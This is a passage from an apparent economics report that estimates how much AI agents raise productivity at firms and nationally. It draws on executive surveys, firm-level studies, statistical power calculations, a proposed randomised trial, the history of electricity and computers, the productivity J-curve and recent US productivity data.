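Together, these changes multiply the gain by more than 20, though none makes a dramatic difference alone. The gain is 28% if people do the extra work at their old speed, and about 41% if agents speed up that work too. A long period of small gains could therefore be followed by a large one, provided that several things improve at once.

Better models alone can't bring this about. If the agent did its tasks instantly and needed no checking, it would save 100% of the time they take, but the firm's gain would reach only 3% with the other assumptions unchanged. A better model would normally also suit more kinds of work, which would help more. Mass deployment would mainly raise the share of suitable work that people give to agents, and that share depends on integration, permissions and training as well as the model. How much of the freed time becomes output depends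 on how the firm reorganises.

Raising one of the four numbers can also lower another, because people tend to start with the tasks where an agent helps most. If extending agents from 30% to 90% of suitable work reduced the average time saved from 40% to 25%, the gain would be 2.25%, rather than the 3.6% it would have been had the time saved stayed at 40%.

An agent that slows people down does more harm than the formula might suggest, because the firm loses all the extra time. If the agent slowed work by 19%, as in METR's first trial, on the pump maker's 2.4 hours a week, the firm would lose about 1.1% of its working time, nearly as much as it gains in the starting case.

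For many firms, even 1.2% is probably too high for now. If only 17.3% of the pump maker's staff used agents, the same share as on OpenAI's employer accounts, and the other assumptions applied to those people, the firm's overall gain would be about 0.2%.

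## Looking for the effect in company results

A gain of 0.2%, or even 1.2%, is hard to notice in a firm whose sales rise and fall by much more than that every year. Surveys of executives are therefore better at detecting large effects than small ones.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had changed the volume of sales per employee at their firm over three years. The five answers ranged from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, and 89% of executives chose the middle one, no effect. The researchers calculated an average gain of 0.29% by counting changes above 5% as 7.5% and smaller ones as 2.5%. Among the 11% of executives who reported an effect, the average gain was about 2.6%.

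Some of the other firms probably gained a little without noticing. If they had all gained 0.3%, the true average would be about 0.56%, almost double the reported figure but still small.

There are good reasons to take these executives seriously. In the American and British surveys, researchers recruited them by telephone to confirm who they were and did not pay them. The executives' past forecasts of their own firms' sales and staffing had also been fairly accurate, which Yotzov and colleagues say makes them more confident in the executives' expectations for AI. That inference goes a little too far, because an executive can know that sales will grow by 4% without knowing how much of the growth is due to AI. Knowing that requires imagining the same firm without AI. The developers in METR's first trial knew their own work very well and still got a similar question badly wrong.

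Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, or less than half a percent a year. 60% expected no effect, and the 12% who expected a gain of more than 5% accounted for over half of the average. American executives were the most optimistic, at 2.3%, while German and Australian executives expected 0.9%. British executives raised their forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year. If they were responding to better models, the next round of the survey should show another increase, since agents improved a lot in 2026.

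McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) gives a more favourable figure, with 37% of surveyed companies reporting that AI had affected their operating profit, though that share had not grown. Answering yes was easier because the question covered any effect on profit, and a firm can raise profit without raising output per worker. Yotzov and colleagues also describe McKinsey's 2025 survey as a paid internet survey, and warn that respondents to such surveys may not really be executives. They cite research in which the share of impostors could exceed 80%. This is a reason to distrust the level of McKinsey's figure more than its trend. But a flat share doesn't show that the effects have stopped growing, because the same companies could be gaining more each year.

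### Perceived gains and implied gains

In late 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives about productivity in two ways. One question was how much AI had changed output per worker. The others were how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, from which the researchers calculated an implied gain:

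*implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI*

Executives' answers on revenue and staffing implied an average productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025. When asked about the gain directly, they reported one about three times as large, close to the 1.8% implied by their expectations for 2026.

Both figures come from executives' answers, not company accounts. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so an increase of "1 to 5%" counted as 3%. Comparing the figures can show whether the executives' answers are consistent with each other, but not which are right.

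Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delay. Staff finish tasks faster, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and better products take a while to bring in sales. If this explanation is right, the gains that executives perceived in 2025 should appear in revenue per worker in 2026. Researchers can check this, but so far it is only what the executives expect.

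Falling prices could produce the same difference without any delay, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers may see no rise in revenue per worker. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) provides some evidence for this from Italy, where firms using AI expected to raise their own prices by less than other firms did. A third possibility is that executives overestimate how much AI helps. Measuring physical output per worker would help to decide between these explanations, because it would have risen by as much as executives think if falling prices explain the difference, and by less if executives are too optimistic.

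The survey also shows that most firms were spending little on AI. The median large firm (500 or more employees) expected to spend $258 per employee in 2026, or about one dollar per working day, and the median small firm expected to spend $357. More than half of all AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training. A dollar a day per employee buys chatbot subscriptions for some of the staff or heavy use of agents by very few of them, so it would be surprising if it had transformed output across the whole firm.

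Investing in AI to develop products and investing in it to reach customers were each associated with an implied gain about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025. Wanting to cut labour costs made no detectable difference. Motives and sector together explained only 6% of the variation between firms, so they are a weak guide to any one company's gain. Gains from reaching more customers may also cancel out across the economy.

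### Linking AI use to company accounts

Company accounts record sales, staff and profit without relying on anyone's judgement of what AI contributed. Researchers still have to find out which firms use AI, and four studies from 2026 did so in different ways. Babina, He and Jiang, in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, counted the people with AI skills whom each firm employed. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used a survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. Ropele and Tagliabracci matched a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to balance sheets and social security records. Yu, Fleming and colleagues, in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score large American companies from 1 to 5 based on what they wrote about AI in their annual reports.

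| Study | What counted as using AI | Period | Result for productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Employing more people with AI skills | 2018 to 2024 | About one percentage point faster growth a year |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Using big data analytics and AI | Before 2026 | 4% higher output per worker |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Using AI, including cloud computing and robotics | AI use in 2024 | Higher output per worker |
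| Yu and colleagues | Describing AI use in the annual report | 2016 to 2025 | No gain in revenue per employee |

None of these results is about agents. The first three studies mostly cover years before agents could do hours of work on their own, and the last one ends before 2026, when the use of agents grew fastest. Most companies will not publish their annual accounts for 2026 until 2027.

The definitions are also too broad. The Italian question gave cloud computing as an example of AI, so a firm that had moved its files to rented servers could have answered yes. Babina and colleagues include people who work on agents, but their measure identifies firms that build AI capability in-house. The pump maker could rent an invoice agent without hiring any AI specialists and would then appear to have invested nothing.

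The scores for the S&P 500 depend on what companies choose to write. Alphabet has had the top score every year since 2016, long before modern agents, while Apple had the bottom score every year up to 2025. The restaurant chain Chipotle went from 4 in 2018 to 1 in 2020. It may have cut back on AI that quickly, or it may just have stopped mentioning it. Yu and colleagues compared industry average scores with the Census Bureau's survey and Ramp's payment data and found a strong correlation, but individual companies' scores could still be wrong.

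Even an accurate label may not show what a firm does with AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting company KPMG took a commercially available AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG's notes on past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Most surveys would put KPMG in the same category as a company that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Only four of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded what firms used AI for.

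### Whether better firms adopt first

Among British firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, those with higher productivity or faster productivity growth in 2025 were more likely to use AI. Larger firms and firms that paid better also used it more. Any simple comparison of users with non-users will therefore count some of the advantages that good firms already had as effects of AI.

Babina and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing growth rather than levels. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026), a summary for the think tank ITIF, reports the effect for a firm whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster than the average firm's. (The standard deviation measures how widely firms are spread around the average; typically about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of it.) Over six years, that firm's sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more than the average firm's,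 and its total factor productivity (TFP) by 7.5 points more. Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and pandemic shocks did not explain the difference.

The same measure of AI investment was not correlated with productivity growth in the previous decade. This is evidence that the effect is real, because if hiring AI specialists were only a sign of good management, it should have been correlated with faster growth then too. But a firm may also hire specialists because it has a promising product and expects to grow. Controlling for past trends doesn't rule this out, since that growth comes after the hiring begins.

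Aldasoro and colleagues use a more elaborate method. For a Portuguese furniture maker with 120 employees, for example, they find American firms in the same sector that resemble it in size, innovation, investment, management and use of outside finance. If 40% of those firms use AI, they assign 40% to the Portuguese firm, whether or not it uses AI itself. They then test whether firms with higher assigned figures are more productive. A talented manager in Portugal can't affect how many American firms use AI, so the method removes the influence of anything peculiar to one European firm.

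The method doesn't remove the influence of traits that similar firms share. Well-managed, innovative firms on both sides of the Atlantic may use more AI and also be more productive for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for country, sector, year and several financial differences, and their 4% estimate is only as reliable as those adjustments. With 800 American firms to draw on, some of the comparison groups must also be small.

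Ropele and Tagliabracci compared how results changed at firms that used AI and firms that didn't. Productivity and profitability rose at the firms that used AI. These firms also employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment. Permanent differences between firms can't produce this result, but a new manager who brought in AI along with other improvements could. Only 11% of the surveyed firms, or about 150, said they were using AI, and the questionnaire had no question about how much they used it.

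### Where the gains come from

The studies that find gains disagree about their source. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. Bob's excavator produced this kind of gain. Babina and colleagues find a gain in TFP, like the one Carlos made by organising the same work better. They trace it to organisation capital, a firm's own lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs build such knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs.

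This matters to a firm deciding whether to invest, because a gain in output per worker may cost as much as it brings in. It also raises a doubt about the 4%. With a capital share of 0.3, the growth formula implies that capital per worker would have to be about 13% higher to raise output per worker by 4%, which is far more than most firms spend on AI. In the American survey, Baslandze and colleagues estimated that capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the implied gain, because most firms rent AI instead of buying it. The European firms that adopted AI were probably also investing in other things, and some of the 4% may come from those investments.

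Both results could be right, because the firms differ. A company that builds its own AI systems may learn things its competitors can't buy, while one that installs standard software may gain only what the software provides. An ordinary firm renting an agent looks more like the second. To get the larger gain, it would have to do something like what KPMG did with its archive.

### Results that show no gain

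Yu and colleagues compared each S&P 500 company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Outside the technology sector, revenue per employee was about 4% lower in years when a company was exploring or piloting AI than in years when it reported no AI use. Once AI had become a core part of the business, revenue per employee was 0.1% lower than in the years of no reported use.

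That last figure is too imprecise to show that there was no effect. Its standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.5% to +7.4%. That range includes both a serious loss and the 4% gain that Aldasoro and colleagues found in Europe. The study rules out a very large average gain and little else. Errors in the scores would also pull the estimate towards zero, because some of the apparent changes in AI use never happened.

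Revenue per employee can also fall because a company is growing. If a company hires 1,000 engineers this year for a product it will sell next year, its revenue per employee drops even if everyone is working more productively. Technology companies with AI at the core of their business had over a third more employees than those that didn't use it.

Profit margins, by contrast, were two to three percentage points lower at companies outside technology that were exploring or piloting AI, and 12.6 points higher at those with AI at their core. The productivity J-curve predicts a dip followed by a rise, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found early losses and later gains in output at American manufacturers. But the average margin in the S&P 500 study was about 12%, so for AI to explain the 12.6-point gap, it would have had to roughly double a typical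 company's profit. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score, so one or two can change the result. In the study's analysis of stock-market value, a negative effect came largely from the dental company Align Technology and the payroll company Paycom, which had both lost value for reasons unrelated to AI.

Yu and colleagues say their results are correlations. Outside technology, the relationship could even be the reverse of what one would expect, with AI appealing most to companies whose staff are less productive.

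Torsten Slok bases his argument on flat revenue per worker and profit margins at most S&P 500 companies. *AI Productivity Growth and Workflow Redesign* reports that he also finds no consistent sign of widespread AI effects in data on employment, inflation and productivity. This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed most large companies, but much weaker evidence about the companies that use AI most, because an average over hundreds of firms can hide their results. By Yu and colleagues' count, AI was at the core of the business at 11% of S&P 500 companies in 2025. If AI had made each of those companies 5% more productive, the average would have risen by about half a percent, and ordinary changes in prices and demand could easily cancel a gain that small.

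Yotzov and colleagues report that, in an earlier study using detailed Danish data, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard estimated that generative AI had very little effect on the labour market in 2024. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools of 2024 were mostly chatbots. Labour-market results are also an indirect guide to productivity, because workers can get more done without any change in employment, hours or wages.

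On balance, the studies suggest a modest gain from AI in general. Castellacci similarly finds that estimated productivity effects in the wider research are positive on average but limited. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different data on AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. That seems a better explanation for the conflicting results than errors by the researchers.

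### Why small effects are hard to detect

Company results vary enormously for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A firm wins a big contract, loses a supplier or raises its prices. Suppose that growth in output per worker has a standard deviation of 25% across firms, an illustrative figure. A researcher compares firms that use agents with firms that don't, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. A common rule of thumb gives the number of firms needed:

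*firms in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²*

For the 1.2% gain in the pump maker example, the rule gives 16 × (25 ÷ 1.2)², or about 7,000 firms in each group. The next table shows the number of firms needed for other effects.

| True effect on output per worker | Where the figure comes from | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Pump maker, with 17.3% of staff using agents | 250,000 |
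| 1.2% | Pump maker, starting case | 7,000 |
| 4% | The European estimate for AI | 625 |
| 28% | Pump maker, all four assumptions improved | 13 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many firms, so agents could be helping thousands of firms without any study being able to show it. But if agents had raised output by 28% at ordinary firms that use them, data from a few dozen firms would be enough to detect it.

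The S&P 500 has too few companies to reliably reveal a small effect. Even if half of them used agents, a simple comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 6% or more. The same is true of the Italian survey, which has about 150 users. Both studies can detect smaller effects than a simple comparison could because they follow the same firms over time, but they are still unlikely to detect a gain of 1%.

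When small studies do find a gain, they can overstate it. With 250 firms in each group, an estimate has to exceed about 4.4% to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.2%, any significant gain will be at least three and a half times the true effect. Journals and newspapers also prefer striking results, so published gains are likely to be larger than the real ones.

Mistakes about which firms use agents make detection even harder. Suppose that a third of the firms recorded as users don't use agents, and a third of those recorded as non-users do. A true effect of 1.2% then appears as 0.4%, and the researcher needs about 62,500 firms in each group instead of 7,000. Such mistakes are likely, because the Census Bureau and the executives' survey differ so much on AI use.

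Better data can reduce the number of firms the comparison needs. Data on each firm's past growth, industry and region may explain enough of the variation to cut the standard deviation from 25% to 10%. The comparison then needs about 1,100 firms in each group.

Adding more firms to a study doesn't correct for better firms adopting agents first, however. If firms that use agents would have grown two percentage points faster anyway, a study of 100,000 firms will produce a very precise estimate of about 3.2% instead of the true 1.2%. This kind of error is more dangerous than a wide confidence interval because it isn't visible in the result.

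### A study that could isolate agents

To isolate the effect of agents, researchers need a comparison group that has the same chatbots, software and training but no agents. They also need to choose at random who gets the agents first, rather than leave that choice to the firm.

A chain of bookkeeping offices could do this without much disruption. It can rarely install an agent everywhere at once, so it could draw lots to give half its offices the agent now and the rest 18 months later. Nobody would have to give up a tool permanently, which should avoid some of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. All offices would keep the chatbots they already had.

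The offices would need to measure finished work per hour worked, for example by counting the sets of accounts that clients accept without corrections. The hours should include reviewers' time and that of the central staff who keep the agent running. The researchers should compare all the offices that drew an early start with all those that drew a late one, including offices where staff ignored the agent. Leaving those offices out would bring back the problem of keener offices adopting first. The researchers could use usage records to see how much of a disappointing result came from people not using the agent.

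Similar offices in one chain differ much less than firms in general. If the standard deviation of their growth in output per hour were 8%, the chain would need about 115 offices in each group to detect a 3% gain, and about 710 in each to detect a 1.2% gain. So even a well-designed trial in a large chain might miss the gain the pump maker could expect.

Competition between the offices could distort the result. If offices with the agent take 2% of the other offices' clients, they will appear to be about 4% ahead, even though the chain has no more clients than before. Assigning the agent by lot to whole towns instead of single offices would mostly prevent this, but would leave fewer units to compare.

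The trial would also have to last long enough for staff to learn what the agent can do after integration, which alone took six months in the pump maker's budget. Quarterly results would show whether the gain was still growing at the end. Unless the chain upgraded the agent during a long trial, the agent would be out of date by the time the results appeared. Upgrading is probably better, because a firm would do that in practice. The trial would then measure the effect of having up-to-date agents rather than one model.

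One chain can't represent the whole economy. A government that helps small manufacturers pay for integration could choose recipients by lottery if it had more applicants than it could fund, then follow the winners and losers through tax and payroll records. This would test agents at ordinary firms with old software, where good evidence is scarcest. It would cover only firms that wanted an agent enough to apply, but those are also the firms most likely to buy one.

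Where nobody will assign agents to firms at random, researchers can look for differences in timing that are close to random. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot used the dates on which firms' existing contracts came up for review, and a similar study could use the dates on which suppliers first offered firms an agent. But an early offer persuades only some firms. If it raised the share using agents by ten percentage points, a true effect of 4% on the users would produce a difference of only 0.4% between firms with early offers and those with later ones. With a standard deviation of 25%, the study would need about 62,500 firms in each group to detect that difference.

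## Reorganisation, delay and the national productivity figures

Even a well-designed trial could miss most of the gain from agents if the gain comes only after firms have rebuilt their procedures. American factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity and see the gain from it.

### Electric motors and computers

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners therefore built factories with many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods up and down the building.

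Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s.

How factories used the motors also mattered. In the "group drive" system, an electric motor turned shafts and belts for a group of machines, so the owner paid for new equipment but kept the old layout. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and redesign how materials moved between them. David found a strong association between the spread of unit drive and the surge in total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing from 1919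 to 1929.

An agent that enters invoices into the pump maker's existing accounting system is rather like group drive. A buyer still raises the order, the warehouse confirms the delivery, and a manager signs off the payment. The firm could move closer to unit drive by agreeing with its regular suppliers to pay automatically whenever a delivery matches the order. Most invoices would disappear, and the agent would deal only with mismatches. But the firm would need new contracts, accurate warehouse records and a manager willing to stop approving each payment.

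Part of the delay with electricity needs no reorganisation to explain it. Suppose each factory that adopts a technology saves a fifth of its inputs, and adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and then slow again. For the whole industry:

*productivity growth = (saving × speed of adoption) ÷ (1 − saving × share that has adopted)*

Productivity then grows fastest when about 53% of factories have adopted the technology. David says that, in general, a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on TFP growth only after adoption passes halfway. In June 2026, about 3.5% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI extensively, so by this calculation the largest effect would still be some way off.

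Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*. By David's account, US labour productivity grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. Growth then picked up, and Syverson (2026) puts the average for the boom of 1995 to 2004 at nearly 3% a year.

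David thinks firms first used personal computers much as factories had used group drive. Many set them up as little more than screens for the old mainframe, and few redesigned the work around them. Even writing a letter now involved company templates, file storage and someone to fix the machine. Some of the gains also went to customers in forms the statistics missed, such as booking a flight by telephone at any hour.

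A simpler explanation for Solow's observation is that computers made up only a small share of output and of the capital stock, an argument Triplett (1999) examines in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimates for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware in use grew by about 17% a year and earned the equivalent of 0.9% of output, while software grew by about 15% a year and earned 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its share gives a combined contribution to output growth of 0.26 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in national figures.

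David objects that this doesn't explain why TFP growth fell from about 1.4% a year before 1966 to almost nothing between 1966 and 1989. He is right, but a slow transition to computers can't explain how the slowdown started either, because it began before the personal computer existed. Both explanations could apply to agents at once, since agents still do a small share of the work and most firms have changed little to accommodate them.

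### How the productivity J-curve works

Syverson, who developed the productivity J-curve with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains it using the example of an office building. If a firm pays a team to put up a building, the accounts record the building as output. If it pays the same team to redesign its procedures, the accounts record the wages but no output, although the new procedures may be useful for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make this intangible investment. Later, measured productivity is too high, because the new procedures help the firm produce more but the accounts don't list them as an input.

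Suppose a firm produces 100 units in 100 hours. For two years it diverts five of every 100 hours to redesigning its work around agents. In the first year nothing else changes, and output drops to 95. In the second year the firm uses half of the new procedures, and each hour of production yields 5% more. By the third year the redesign is complete, all 100 hours go to production again, and each hour yields 10% more than at the start. For simplicity, the table leaves out the cost of renting the agent.

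| Per 100 paid hours | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on production | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Units produced (measured productivity) | 100 | 95 | 99.75 | 110 |
| Value of the redesign work, in units | 0 | 5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Cost of using the redesign, in hours | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Corrected productivity | 100 | 100 | 103 | 107 |

The corrected figure includes the redesign work in output and the cost of using the redesign in inputs. As with a machine, that cost consists of the value lost as the procedures go out of date and the return required on the money invested in them. The 1.5 and 3 hours are assumptions.

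Measured productivity falls by 5%, almost recovers, and then rises by 10% in one year. Corrected productivity never falls, and ends up 7% higher instead of 10%. During the two-year redesign, the firm gives up 5.25 units for every 100 it would have made in a year, and it recovers them a little over six months into the third year.

If the redesign fails, output falls from 100 to 95, stays there for the second year, and then returns to 100. In the first year, the successful and failed firms' accounts look the same. The correction is also wrong for the failed firm, because it values the redesign at what it cost. Those hours produced nothing useful, so the measured figure of 95 was right. David warns that firms adapting to a new technology put some of their resources into "blind alleys", and that nothing guarantees a positive effect on the economy in the meantime.

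In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted American data for the intangible investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, and estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They used a model to infer this because national accounts barely record such investment. Syverson adds that measured productivity could stay too low for well over a decade.

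The J-curve lowers measured growth only while the share of diverted hours is rising, which limits how much it can hide. If a firm always diverts 5% of its hours, its productivity looks 5% too low, but its measured growth rate is correct. For the J-curve to hide a gain of one percentage point a year for five years, firms across the economy would have to divert another 1% of their hours each year until they reached 5%, or two hours of each worker's 40-hour week. If only the firms that use AI were reorganising, and they employed a third of the workforce, they would have to divert about 15% of their hours. The J-curve could therefore easily be hiding a small gain from AI, but is unlikely to be hiding a very large one.

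### Whether firms are reorganising

In 2026, Genpact, which installs agents for its clients, surveyed 2,005 executives in 17 industries. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 79% had agents in production but only 9% had completed a significant redesign of how their organisation operates. The most common obstacle, cited by 46%, was difficulty putting freed time to use.

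Most of them had planned for this problem, as 77% said their organisation had a defined approach to redeploying the time. At least 23% must therefore have had an approach and still found redeploying the time difficult. Elena Christopher, who led the research, said that freed time does not become freed capacity until someone is responsible for how it is used.

The pump maker's agent frees 100 hours a month, but in three-minute pieces spread over several clerks. To use that time, a manager has to combine it, for instance by giving the remaining invoice work to fewer people and moving one clerk to chasing late payments for part of the week. The firm may also need to change its targets. If it judges clerks by the number of invoices they enter, a clerk who finishes early has little reason to start on anything else. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that inflexible goals can limit the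 gains from AI, as can layers of management, poor incentives, and differences in how well and how quickly people learn to use it. They include these factors in an economic model but don't measure how large each one is.

Genpact benefits if companies believe they need a redesign, and the Newsweek article reporting its survey also advertises a webinar that Genpact sponsored. The answers are executives' own assessments, and Christopher acknowledged that some executives may have counted chatbots as agents, which could help explain why 79% is so far above other estimates. On average, the executives said 49% of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. But only 15% said their organisation had fully connected its AI spending to profit and loss, so most must have judged value in some other way.

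Genpact also found that 51% of the companies it ranked highest were redesigning their whole organisation, compared with 17% of the rest. However, the ranking reflects how far a company has adapted its operations as well as the value it gets from AI, which Genpact had just added to its criteria. Companies that are redesigning themselves would therefore tend to rank higher whether or not the redesign had helped them, so the difference is weak evidence for reorganising.

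One of Genpact's cases shows what a redesign might involve. A life sciences company gave AI tools to individual scientists, who found them helpful, but after a year its time to market hadn't fallen as much as it had hoped. It then built a single agent for all the scientists, who helped to train it. The agent drew on about 10,000 existing laboratory procedures to help design experiments. This is a plausible way to turn individual gains into a gain for the company, but a measured fall in time to market would be much better evidence.

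Executives Peck heard at a private dinner also thought entire workflows might need to be redesigned. Anthropic lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to sell shares to the public. An AI company has an incentive to blame its customers' habits rather than its product, but it also has good reason to be careful about what it tells investors.

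In November 2026, economists told the chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, that firms rather than the technology were setting the pace of adoption. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) also describes AI use as "wide but shallow". Baslandze and colleagues described it in almost the same way after surveying finance executives, and OpenAI's usage records fit that description too. Firms may be using AI lightly because they haven't reorganised yet, or because only light use is profitable.

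### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

People remember electricity and computers because they succeeded. Technologies that took a lot of investment and delivered little are rarely cited as precedents, so patience looks wiser in hindsight than it is. David calculated that the share of factory power from motors that drove individual machinery grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But he warned that such close matches are probably coincidences and that nobody can predict a technology's path from that of an earlier one.

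Agents also need much less new equipment than electricity did. To get the full benefit of electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a different kind of building, so had good reason to wait until the old building wore out. A firm can rent an agent and leave the data centres to its supplier. The median large firm in the survey of finance executives planned to spend only about a dollar per employee per working day on AI. The smaller investment should make the delay shorter than it was for electricity, unless the slowest part is changing how people work.

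Agents may help with the reorganisation itself, since they can write connecting software, clean up records and draft new procedures. Electric motors could not help redesign a factory. In the pump maker's three-year budget, €44,000 of the €60,000 for integration was for preparing the data, connecting the accounting system and building a test set. If agents halved that €44,000, the project would break even in month 25 instead of month 36. The Bun rewrite suggests that old software, another common obstacle, may also become cheaper to replace. Agents would help less with persuading the manager to give up signing payments or deciding which department should lose a post.

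Rapid improvement could lengthen the delay instead. A firm that designs its procedures around an agent that needs checking after every ten steps may have to redesign them a year later, when a better agent needs checking after every hundred. David noticed a similar problem with personal computers, where constant innovation kept people from settling into efficient routines. A sensible manager might wait until agents change more slowly. On balance, 40 years looks far too long for agents, but the history of electricity is not a good basis for choosing a shorter figure.

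### Telling a delayed gain from a small one

Some forecasters expect the gain to stay small. BMO Economics reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and raise output by 1% by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Over ten years, the revised estimate would make labour productivity 10% to 13% higher than it would otherwise be. BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

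A disappointing national figure for 2026 would fit either forecast, so the delay explanation has to be tested on particular firms.

If two firms rent the same agent and only one spends many hours redesigning its work, the J-curve implies that this firm should do worse than the other at first and overtake it later. Its output per hour should jump as the redesign ends, even if the agent hasn't improved. If agents instead have little effect because other steps in the work are weak links that no redesign can fix, the firm's output per hour should only return to roughly its starting level.

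A redesign can raise productivity without any AI, so comparing firms that redesigned with firms that didn't would be misleading. The pump maker, for example, could pay suppliers on delivery using ordinary software. The chain of bookkeeping offices could separate the two effects by randomly assigning each office an agent, a redesign, both or neither. If the J-curve is the right explanation for agents, the offices with both should eventually gain more than the gain from an agent alone plus the gain from a redesign alone. The chain would need to record the hours spent on redesign and keep measuring for at least a year or two after the redesign ended.

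The best evidence so far for a dip in productivity followed by a rise comes from McElheran and colleagues' study of American manufacturers, but the study covered industrial AI that predates current agents. Stock prices are weaker evidence. A July note from the Federal Reserve Board (2026) reports that financial markets have reacted strongly to AI news, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation. Share prices would look the same whether investors were valuing new procedures that the accounts leave out or were too optimistic.

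### American productivity since 2022

US labour productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The other figures in the table are Syverson's.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | About 1.5% |
| Since mid-2022 | About 2.2% |
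| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has clearly been faster than in the 2010s. Syverson calculates that if it stays at 2.2%, GDP per person will be 7% higher after ten years than it would have been at the old rate. But growth in the latest year, when agents improved greatly, was no faster than in the years just before.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the original pickup. Syverson notes that the pickup began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and at about the time Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, also conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, and that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. They find clearer signs of AI in prices. Demand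 from data centres has made memory chips and other goods more expensive, software prices have also risen, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

Carollo and colleagues published their paper on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it contains little evidence about the second half of the year. They also looked mainly at generative AI in general, not agents.

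Other economists see a larger effect of AI in the productivity figures. The St. Louis Fed found that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Across the whole economy it rose about 2.2%. The St. Louis Fed describes this as a possible early sign of gains from AI.

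Output per worker in the information sector has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so the 13.7% increase is less unusual than it looks when compared with the whole economy. About six percentage points of it need a new explanation. The sector has 1.8% of American jobs and its output per worker is about four times the national average, so it accounts for very roughly 7% of output. Six extra points there would add about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be more than half of the difference in growth between the 2010s and the years since 2022, but national growth didn't speed up in that year, so something else must have offset it.

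Agents may not have caused those six points either. The information sector includes data-centre companies, whose output rises when the rest of the economy buys more AI, whether or not the buyers benefit. A data centre's expensive equipment also raises output per worker, as Bob's excavator did, without necessarily raising TFP. One year is also a short period for judging a sector this small.

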